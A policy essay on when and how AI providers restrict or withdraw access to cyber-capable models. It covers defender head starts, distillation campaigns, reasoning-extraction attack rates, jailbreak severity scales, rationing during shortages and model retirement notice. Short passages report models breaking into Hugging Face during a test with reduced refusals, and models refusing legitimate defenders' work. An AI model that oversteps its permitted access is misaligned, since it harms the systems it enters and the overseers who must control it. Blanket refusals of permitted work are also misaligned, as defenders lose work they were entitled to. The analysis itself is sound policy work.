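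A regulator can require a utility to deliver electricity at a certain voltage, and customers can check that they are getting it. The biggest obstacle to regulating AI models in the same way is that an equivalent standard for good advice or sound code would be much harder to write. Open-weight models are more like electricity because a customer can change hosting companies much as a household changes electricity retailers, although the customer still has to transfer the conversation to the new host.

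## Does restricting access prevent misuse, and who bears the cost?

Losing access to a model can harm people, so a restriction has to prevent enough harm to justify it. The main argument for restricting models that are good at hacking is that it gives defenders time. These models can find previously unknown software flaws, and if defenders get access first, they can fix those flaws before attackers have anything as good.

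Giving defenders access first works only if attackers lack a comparable tool for long enough that defenders can both find and repair flaws. The model's abilities also mustn't leak in the meantime.

### How long defenders stay ahead

Recent estimates put open-weight models several months to just under a year behind the frontier. Leicht's *Cut Off* places "fast followers" such as DeepSeek six to nine months behind, though this is a policy writer's estimate, not a measurement. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for a British defence and security institute, says the usual figure of a few months is widely cited but poorly proven. It also says some open models now come close to the best closed ones on cybersecurity tests, though closed models are still better at the hardest reasoning about exploits. An attacker who needs only ordinary hacking skills may therefore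 not have to wait for open models to catch up.

The lead over rival closed models can be even shorter. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and gave it to a few dozen organisations. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute tested both models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos completed it in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two, as The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* reports. With ten runs each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

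Within a few weeks, anyone could buy access to a model roughly as capable as the restricted one, but they couldn't easily use it to write exploits because the public version of GPT-5.5 refused to. After those first weeks, defenders were ahead mainly because of the safeguards on public models.

### GPT-6.2 and the two-week lead

The same thing happened faster in November. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its strongest cybersecurity model, to a small group of vetted customers. Twelve days later it put GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on general sale. The payments news site PYMNTS wrote that these models had capabilities comparable to GPT-6 Cyber's, and that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as defenders.

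That is right about ability. OpenAI rated all three models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. In its test on recently disclosed Chrome flaws, even the cheaper Sol got its own code to run in 50.5% of attempts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Outside testers disagreed about how much had changed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the AI Security Institute placed Astra at the frontier, while the security firm Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. In Irregular's tests, no model broke into a fully protected target.

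But PYMNTS leaves out the tighter blocks on the public versions, which OpenAI relaxes only for customers with Daybreak Red approval. A criminal who buys GPT-6.2 gets a very capable model, but must find a way around its refusals to do much of what they want. The vetted teams keep their advantage as long as nobody can do that reliably, and it is hard to predict how long that will be.

If the safeguards failed at once, would a lead of 12 days have been any use? That depends on how quickly repairs reach users. Suppose defenders find 1,000 flaws on the first day, and the number still open to attack halves at a steady rate. The table shows how many remain when attackers catch up:

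| Time to halve the number | After 12 days | After 90 days | After 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 435 | 2 | 0 |
| 30 days | 758 | 125 | 16 |
| 90 days | 912 | 500 | 250 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that a short lead mostly helps products that update themselves, such as web browsers. It does little for a factory that can install updates only when it shuts down for maintenance.

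Attackers also learn where a flaw was when its fix is published. The Chrome test used flaws that had become public between June and August 2026, and Astra exploited them in more than half of its attempts. People who are slow to update may be in more danger after a fix is released than before. A head start for the software's maker means that a fix exists, but it doesn't remove this danger.

### What defenders found and what they fixed

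Project Glasswing's figure of 129,000 vulnerabilities counts discoveries. OpenAI has published a little more about what happened after GPT-6 Cyber's discoveries. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity, and Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. The model also helped write working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

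It is unclear how many of the Linux flaws have been fixed. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a report that the owners had patched everything. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) says that OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches and that other fixes were still in progress. The second account is more plausible given the scale of the work.

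The Linux project gives better evidence of a restricted model's value than the Glasswing count does, because it includes a comparison with another model. With the same testing system, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited only 166 flaws. But Sol was an older model, and a comparison with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on general sale, would have shown more clearly what the restricted model added.

The search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each of the 948 flaws. A large company can easily afford that, but most volunteers who maintain free software can't. The volunteers also have to check each proposed patch, so finding flaws faster doesn't necessarily speed up repairs.

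Codex Security, a tool that OpenAI was making more widely available, scans code and proposes fixes. By April 2026 it had contributed to more than 3,000 repairs of critical or high-severity flaws, and OpenAI had reached over 1,000 open-source projects with free scanning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). The first figure is one of the clearer counts of actual repairs.

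### What attackers were using

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers ran automated programs designed for security testers, using cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC thought ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

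The attackers used the programs to look for things like leaked passwords and badly configured servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* cites a count of 10,848 services running such programs on 8,105 computers. Restricting the strongest models does little to stop such attacks, since the attackers didn't need those models. This supports Hurel's worry that attention to frontier models distracts from basics such as secure sign-in and resistance to phishing.

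Restriction might still prevent rarer and more serious attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The people involved used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, an attempt at copying, involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model.

That is what you would expect if the restrictions worked, but there are other explanations. Fable had been publicly available for only about two months of that period, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it noticed. The copying case provides slightly more direct evidence. The Chinese company Zhipu targeted Fable's hacking abilities and switched to the older Opus 4.6 when Anthropic strengthened its protection, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026). The safeguards pushed the copying towards a weaker model but didn't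 end it.

Limits on customers also don't prevent accidents at the developer itself. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports that in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in which OpenAI had reduced their refusals. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the break-in.

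### Resold accounts and copied abilities

People can get around access restrictions by buying a resold account, stealing one or opening one under a false identity. A provider that notices can close the account, but it cannot shut off a model that another company has already trained on its model's answers, a practice known as distillation.

The companies' own figures suggest that copying has become very common:

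| Reported by | Period in 2026 | Suspected copiers | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reported in February | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges, about 24,000 accounts |
| Anthropic | May to July | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges, more than 3,500 accounts |
| Anthropic | 14 days in July | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million exchanges |
| Anthropic | 17 days in June and July | Zhipu | Over 3.4 million exchanges, 273 accounts |
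| OpenAI | July | People linked to Moonshot, perhaps others | 16,000 requests, over 4,000 accounts |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), and the number of Alibaba accounts comes from Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic*. These are accusations by competitors. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. The same article reports that OpenAI said the attempts it recorded hadn't necessarily succeeded.

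The number of closed accounts is a poor measure of how well a provider controls copying, because use per account varies widely. The accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged about 670 exchanges each, while those Anthropic linked to Alibaba averaged about 43,000. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that by November OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week. Some copiers don't need an account. For example, Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from data suppliers.

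Copying a model matters for safety because the copy may learn the model's skills without its refusals. To test whether hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning makes copying harder, OpenAI trained two versions of a student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive security. One version saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw the summaries that ordinary users get. The version that saw the exact reasoning usually did better at the start, but after further training it kept its lead only when it could use the most computing power. Hiding the reasoning may therefore slow copying, but the student still learned a good deal from the summaries.

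OpenAI has made the hidden reasoning much harder to extract. In its own automated tests, one kind of extraction attempt succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The lower rate is still about one success in 500 attempts, and copiers make many attempts.

None of the seven Chinese laboratories that Anthropic named targeted the Mythos models, according to unwire.hk. Vetting every user seems to have protected Mythos better than account checks protected the public models. But Mythos and Fable have the same weights, so someone who gets past Fable's safeguards could copy much of what Mythos can do.

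### Researchers and small firms that miss out

OpenAI acknowledges that its limits on Astra stop some government agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work on their own security weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) found that leading models refused many defenders' requests at high rates. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of tasks, while GPT-6 Astra refused all of them for a user with Daybreak Blue, the tier meant for defenders.

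Some researchers complain that restricted access leaves them worse equipped than attackers, who can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and start work the same day. The complaint is strongest for routine attacks, where open models are good enough. If closed models are better at the hardest exploits, relaxing their limits for everyone would help attackers with those exploits too. Nobody has published a count of the flaws that went unrepaired because a model refused to help, so it is hard to say how much the restrictions hinder repairs.

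Vetting also costs a small firm more in proportion to its size. An application that took $20,000 of staff time would cost 4% of annual revenue for a firm that earns $500,000 and 0.004% for one that earns $500 million. Leicht expects that only start-ups able to pay for lawyers and lobbyists will get onto the best lists.

OpenAI says it wants to reach legitimate users of all sizes. In December 2026 it offered up to $25 million in cloud credits for security work in essential services, with up to $50,000 for each eligible customer, according to ETV Bharat's *సైబర్ భద్రతకు OpenAI కొత్త అస్త్రం* (2026). That is enough for 500 customers at the full amount. The credits help a water company that already qualifies but can't afford the model, though not a two-person testing firm that fails the checks.

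Large companies gain from restricted access even if nobody intends it. Hurel points out that early access can bring a company government contracts and keep competitors out. Smaller developers face a similar disadvantage because, as Stan noted, the White House previewed its unpublished review framework mainly to large companies.

### Leicht's argument about middle powers

Many wealthy countries have no frontier AI company and plan to buy what they need, which Leicht thinks is a mistake. Microsoft could supply its software to one more customer at almost no cost, so it had good reason to sell everywhere. An AI provider uses scarce chips for every answer, so a new country's business is worth less to it and that country has less bargaining power. Fear of misuse and copying will also make providers more selective, and the US government may use access as leverage in trade disputes.

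Leicht argues that waiting a year for prices to fall may leave these countries with models that aren't good enough, because their companies and security agencies compete with rivals who have the newest ones.

Writing before the summer of 2026, Leicht expected access to the best models to become scarcer and more expensive. Anthropic and OpenAI have since sold Fable 5 and GPT-6.2 to ordinary customers in many countries, and GPT-6.2 Astra costs developers 20% less than GPT-6 Astra did. Competition between providers has kept general access wider than he predicted. But the June shutdown was very close to what he feared the US government would do, and the least restricted security models are still available only to a few selected users.

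Leicht suggests that allies offer American companies cheap power for data centres in return for guaranteed access. If a company broke its promise, the host country could switch off the power, leaving an expensive data centre idle. That threat would give American companies a reason to lobby against cutting off allies' access, and might discourage them from favouring customers at home. It wouldn't have helped on 12 June, when Anthropic would have risked criminal penalties by keeping such a promise. Lobbying might have shortened the shutdown, but it probably wouldn't have prevented it.

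### RUSI's argument about decisions behind closed doors

Hurel is concerned about who makes these decisions. Security scholars call it "securitisation" when leaders present an issue as a threat so grave that a small group must handle it outside ordinary politics. Hurel thinks this is happening to AI access. Hurel accepts that there are reasonable grounds for tiers, including the vetting of experts, but asks who sets them, by what published criteria, and what someone denied access can do about it.

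The June executive order allows 30 days of early access for security reviews. Hurel asks whether a review needs that long, or whether 30 days was just the period the two sides could agree on. Without a shared standard, each company also has to negotiate with the government alone, and a company that officials have just labelled a supply-chain risk cannot realistically refuse a request, even one described as voluntary.

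The best argument for secrecy is that officials sometimes have to act within hours on information they can't publish, and that a public threshold would show developers how to stay just below it. International standards also take years to write. Hurel concedes the point about speed and proposes starting with a few basics, such as published criteria for what triggers a review and what a trusted partner must do.

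I see no conflict between those basics and the argument for secrecy. A flaw has to stay secret only until someone fixes it, and the government could explain an emergency decision afterwards. The government needs a different reason to hide the rules for choosing partners.

### Second suppliers and open models

The simplest way for customers to protect themselves is to keep a second supplier, as Windsurf did when it steered its users to Gemini after losing Claude. This helps when one company withdraws access, but it helps less when a government restricts it. A French hospital with contracts at both Anthropic and OpenAI still depends on the US government for access to both. Running an open model on its own computers avoids this, but the hospital has to pay for the hardware and accept a weaker model.

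Governments have also started to hedge against losing access to American AI. Hurel lists regional projects such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, and notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen. In Britain, a group that includes BAE Systems and Thales UK has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Microsoft has responded to the worry by promising to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its cloud services in Europe.

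Some of this came before the shutdown. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT in February 2026, four months before Anthropic switched off Fable. Countries also want models that work well in their own languages. The shutdown gave people who already worried about dependence a good example, and it may have sped up plans they already had.

### How cutting people off can reduce control

A provider can monitor and stop only the people who use its service. If customers move to open models because they have been cut off or fear they will be, the provider can no longer monitor or stop them.

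Suppose 100 people misuse a hosted model and the provider catches 80 of them before they do any damage. The other 20 each do one unit of harm. Now suppose new restrictions drive half of the 100 to an open model that nobody monitors. The provider catches 40 of the 50 who stay, and the other 10 still do one unit of harm each. Nobody stops the 50 who leave. If each of them does half a unit of harm with the open model, total harm rises from 20 units to 35. It falls only if each does less than a fifth of a unit.

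The better a provider's monitoring, the more it loses by driving people away. This calculation assumes that people who are caught give up, but they can also move to an open model. That makes monitoring less valuable and weakens the case against cutting off access.

A company can also revoke access too late. Anthropic found that a consultant in Mali had used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards, and judged that the account was linked to the country's state security agency. The finished system runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the account. Closing the account could only end Claude's help with future versions.

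The evidence that revocation weakens control is suggestive at best. The NCSC found attackers using open models, but it didn't say bans were the reason, and low prices are enough to explain the choice. Hurel gives examples of countries hedging but no figures on how many customers have moved. Zhipu's switch to Opus 4.6 kept it on a service Anthropic could still monitor. Providers could test this by comparing customers who relied heavily on Fable before 12 June with similar customers who didn't, and checking how many in each group were running an open model six months later.

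## How can access be designed so that withdrawing it does less harm?

A provider can limit the harm by choosing how to withdraw access based on its reason for doing so. When chips run short, it can warn people and let them choose what to give up. When it suspects someone of misuse, a warning might help that person finish an attack. When a model seems unsafe, millions of innocent users may have to move to another one within hours.

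The table lists a procedure for each case. A dagger (†) marks something that at least one provider does or has done. The other entries are suggestions.

| | Capacity is short | A user may be misusing the model | The model seems unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Demand passes a published threshold | Signs of misuse that a person has reviewed, or an attack in progress | A confirmed jailbreak or fault above a set severity |
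| Smallest group to cut | Customers who took a discount for less reliable service† | One account† | Everyone, but only for the dangerous kind of task† |
| Notice | Minutes for long jobs | None if it could help an attacker† | As much as the danger allows |
| Running sessions | Save, then pause | Stop actions at once | Finish the current step if it is harmless |
| Fallback | The user chooses to wait or take a weaker model | A weaker model for ordinary work | A named older model† |
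| Saved work | Full access | A copy to read and download, unless it is dangerous | Full access |
| Compensation | A discount in advance† or credit afterwards† | A refund if the review clears the user | A refund for the lost service |
| Appeal | Against the priority class | To someone who didn't make the decision, with a deadline | By the developer and by customers |
| Restoration | Automatic, most urgent work first | The old approval returns without a new application | In stages† |

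### Sharing out a six-hour shortage

Suppose a provider's chips can do 100 units of work an hour and its customers use all of that capacity. The customers are a hospital, a security team fighting off an intruder, a company running long agent jobs, and casual users. A fault then disables 30% of the chips for six hours.

The hospital and the security team could suffer serious harm from a delay, so they keep their full service. The agent company can postpone 20 of its 45 units until the next day, but its agents need ten minutes to finish what they are doing and save a checkpoint. Until then, the provider has to find all 30 units elsewhere. It cuts back casual users' service first, because most of them can ask again later.

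| Units per hour | Normal | First 10 minutes | Rest of the six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Security team | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Agent company | 45 | 45 | 25 |
| Casual users | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 70 |

Casual users also switch to a smaller model that needs three-quarters as much computing. For the first ten minutes the provider can answer only a third of their questions, but after that it can answer them all. The agent company builds up a backlog of about 117 units. If demand falls to 80 units an hour overnight, the provider can clear the backlog in about six hours.

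Some casual users may be in a crisis, so conversations about suicide or a medical emergency should stay open even in the first ten minutes. OpenAI already detects some sensitive conversations and routes them to a different model. A few people might fake an emergency to skip the queue, but that would do little harm compared with cutting off someone who needed help.

In a deeper shortage, the provider would have to consider what the hospital uses its five units for. The hospital can delay writing up notes to free capacity for software that must warn nurses immediately about a failing patient. Ranking tasks therefore wastes less capacity than ranking customers, provided the hospital labels its requests honestly.

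### What happens when customers exaggerate

The agent company does better if it calls all its work urgent. If everyone makes the same claim, the labels tell the provider nothing and it has to cut everyone by 30%:

| Units per hour after the first 10 minutes | Honest labels | Agent company exaggerates | Everyone claims urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Security team | 10 | 10 | 7 |
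| Agent company | 25 | 45 | 31.5 |
| Casual users | 30 | 10 | 28 |

The agent company gains from exaggerating whether or not the others do. The hospital and the security team lose nearly a third of their service even though they told the truth.

A discount can give a company a financial reason to be honest about which work can wait, as interruptible electricity contracts do. Suppose the 20 postponable units cost a total of $1,000 an hour at the standard price and $500 if the company agrees to wait during shortages. Calling them urgent would cost the company an extra $360,000 over a 30-day month. If there is one shortage a month, the company would pay the extra only if it would lose more than $360,000 from the delay, in which case the work really was urgent. Like PG&E's customers, it has to choose before it knows when a shortage will come.

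A discount works less well for a hospital with a small budget. The provider could give the hospital priority based on evidence of its role, as the US government does for telephone calls, and limit how many requests it can label urgent. After a shortage, the provider could check when each customer collected its "urgent" results. A customer who didn't collect them until the next morning probably didn't need them that night.

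### Cutting off one suspect instead of a whole firm

A provider can cut off a small group of users only if it can tell them apart from everyone else. Suppose a testing firm has 75 approved users and one of them seems to be attacking a bank. If they all share an API key, the provider has to stop all 75 or none. If each user signs in separately, it can stop the suspect and let the others finish their work.

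Separate sign-ins also let the provider, or anyone who steals its records, see what each tester does. As one compromise, the firm could give each tester a random number and keep the list of names itself. The provider could then block user 37 without knowing who that was, and the firm would know whom to question. This protects honest employees, but it fails if the firm is the attacker or wants to shield the culprit.

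Records of the work are a separate risk, which the customer-held storage that Anthropic plans would reduce.

The June order would have required much more personal information, because Anthropic would have needed to know every user's nationality in advance to cut off only foreigners. Collecting passports from hundreds of millions of people would attract thieves and make it easier to exclude people by nationality. American security executives, who had also lost access to the model, protested against the June shutdown. A ban that affected only foreigners might have met less resistance and lasted longer.

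Registration could be voluntary for most people. A hospital that wants to keep its service during a restriction could prove its identity beforehand, while a student who prefers to stay anonymous could accept a higher risk of losing access. Providers can also narrow a restriction without identifying anyone, by blocking only certain kinds of tasks.

If attackers are rare, most users who trigger a warning will be honest, so the provider should begin with the narrowest restriction that stops the suspected harm. It could block only exploit writing while a person reviews the case. If the review clears the user, the provider should restore the approval automatically. The Daybreak Blue users who lost access through OpenAI's own technical fault had to apply again instead.

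### How to score a jailbreak

When a jailbreak makes a model seem unsafe, the right response depends on how serious the jailbreak is. In June 2026, Anthropic and other companies began drafting a scale that scores jailbreaks on how much they add to what existing tools can do, how broad they are, and how easy they are to use and to find. Anthropic proposed using the score to decide its response, but described only how it would respond to the most severe jailbreaks. If someone were using one to devastate power grids or banks, for example, Anthropic would start putting temporary defences in place as soon as it confirmed the severity.

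In July, Anthropic published a more detailed draft with five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Evaluators add up scores on the four measures to get a provisional level. They can raise that level, for instance if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, scoring stops at CJS-0, however easy the jailbreak is to use.

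Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, a CJS-4 jailbreak is 125 times as serious as a CJS-1.

The newest version comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum scores each measure from zero to three:

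| Measure | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Takes heavy spending, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

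The first two measures give a severity rating and the last two give a likelihood rating. These two ratings together produce a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the result. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.

In both versions, the score depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had helped someone find the flaw before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

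Because the scale measures only the danger a jailbreak adds beyond widely available tools, it gives a provider a reason to lift old restrictions as public tools improve. But if one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, that model becomes a widely available tool, and similar jailbreaks of other companies' models score lower even though the overall danger has grown.

### From a score to a response

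Software security has long used this kind of scoring. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, and in two newer systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and SSVC helps an organisation decide what to do about it. The two newer systems exist partly because a severity score alone isn't enough to decide how quickly to act.

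A jailbreak scale also needs a response for each level. The responses below are a suggestion and don't come from Anthropic or the Forum:

| Level | What users lose | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 | Nothing | None needed |
| CJS-1 | The full model's answer to requests that use the technique | A message when it happens |
| CJS-2 | The affected kind of task, unless they have approval | A day |
| CJS-3 | The whole subject, outside the most thoroughly vetted tier | Hours |
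| CJS-4 | Possibly the whole model | Minutes, or none |

Amazon's jailbreak of Fable would probably have been rated CJS-0, since Anthropic found that weaker models could write the same attack code. Anthropic wrote the scale and ran the tests, so officials might reasonably have disagreed. But even if they had rated the jailbreak CJS-3, Fable would have lost only its cybersecurity abilities, and lawyers, teachers and most other users could have kept using it.

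Access to a whole model should be withdrawn only if there is evidence of actual or imminent severe harm. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that one of its authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models. If a jailbreak's breadth alone justified a shutdown, those two models would rarely be available. Kumari's *Explained* reports that Microsoft also recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data.

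Giving running agents time to stop safely can be worthwhile even during an emergency. Suppose 10,000 agents are running, and stopping them instantly would cause $500,000 of damage through half-finished changes. Giving them ten minutes to stop would avoid $400,000 of that. If there is a 1% chance that an attacker uses those ten minutes to do $20 million of damage, the expected cost of the delay is $200,000, so it is worthwhile. If the chance is 10%, the expected cost is $2 million, and the provider should stop all the agents immediately.

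None of these scores covers a model that does damage without a jailbreak, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. When a model does such damage, the provider should first remove its ability to run code, spend money or contact other systems. People could still use it to read their saved work and write a handover note for the next model.

### How much notice providers give before retiring a model

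A planned retirement leaves the most room for warning, but providers differ widely in what they promise:

| Provider | Promised notice | What happens on the date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised ones, as little as two weeks for previews | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Requests fail |
| Microsoft | A date set at launch, usually 18 months ahead, and a reminder at least 60 days before | Many customers move to a newer model automatically |
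| Google | Advance notice of the exact date, with no stated minimum | Google has sent requests for some retired models to newer ones |

Microsoft gives customers the most advance notice of a model's retirement, because they know roughly how long the model will last when they decide whether to build on it. Its terms as of May 2026 also gave them about 90 days to test the replacement. Microsoft doesn't extend retirement dates.

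A provider can give less notice than it advertises. OpenAI gave GPT-5's API customers exactly six months' notice, until 11 December 2026. But on 14 October it announced that it would shut down the remaining standard versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months later, on 14 January 2027, and didn't explain why the notice was shorter. By the end of October a customer had complained on OpenAI's community forum that the shutdown lacked the required notice.

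Anthropic has kept to its minimum of 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but it no longer gives much more than that. In 2025, it gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3. According to the dates on Anthropic's list, every retirement it has announced since December 2025 came with 60 to 62 days' notice.

In June, Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed 16 October 2026 as the earliest possible shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 2 November, Google announced that the model would shut down on 1 December, 29 days later. Gemini 4 Argon got two weeks' notice, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's notes. Its replacement costs the same per token but may use more tokens on hard tasks.

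Requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. TecAdmin's *Gemini 2.5 Pro & Flash Shutdown on 1 Dec 2026* warns that a program can keep running while the quality, speed and cost of its answers change. Some requests may still fail because the new model doesn't accept all the old settings. This kind of switch is more suitable for a chatbot that recommends films than for an agent that can issue refunds.

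Microsoft lets many customers choose in advance whether their service will switch to the new model or stop when the old one is withdrawn. Other providers could offer the same choice, since only the customer knows whether a wrong answer would be worse than no answer.

The length of notice can also vary by type of customer. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, business and education customers could keep using it in their own custom chatbots for another seven weeks. The extension helped organisations that had work to move, but not the individuals who had grown attached to the model.

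Giving users longer notice means keeping the model running for longer, which takes computing power. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number it serves. A provider could share that cost with users by charging more for a model in its last months. OpenAI may let some developers pay for dedicated capacity after the official shutdown date.

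These promises don't cover emergencies, so customers also need a plan for losing access at short notice. OpenAI allows itself to move faster for safety or legal reasons, and Microsoft can retire a model early over a security problem.

### Continuity duties and shutdown drills

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, companies that host models, businesses that offer them to the public, and users to secure the systems they control. It also calls for better responses to security incidents. Such rules could prevent some interruptions, while a continuity duty would set out what a provider owes its customers once one has begun.

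Four obligations would cover much of the harm:

- Keep unfinished work available to its owner for at least 30 days, in a format another company's model can read.
- Name a fallback model in advance and tell the customer which tasks it refuses.
- Tell users when the model has changed and why, unless the reason would help an attacker.
- Keep an emergency contact for customers whose work affects people's lives.

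The duty should cover the customer's work and the move to another model. It shouldn't require a provider to keep any particular model running, because that could prevent the provider from withdrawing a dangerous one. Governments that order a shutdown would need a matching duty to say whether work in progress may finish. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act normally gives the developer time to respond, which it could use to prepare its customers.

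A shutdown drill would show whether these arrangements work. The provider and a volunteer customer could agree on a day when the main model stops responding to a test copy of the customer's system. The copy would use fake payments and email addresses, so mistakes would do no harm. The provider and customer would then measure how long it took for work to resume, how much work the customer lost, and how many actions the replacement model repeated.

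Southern California Edison tests customers who repeatedly fail to cut their electricity use when asked. An AI provider could likewise offer a discount only for work that a customer has shown it can pause.

Drills take money and staff time, so a two-person company that uses a chatbot for marketing shouldn't have to run them. The case for requiring them is strongest at hospitals, utilities and other organisations where losing a model could endanger people. During a drill, a security team might discover that its fallback model refuses to examine an attacker's code. The team could then arrange approval with a second provider before it needs that provider's model.
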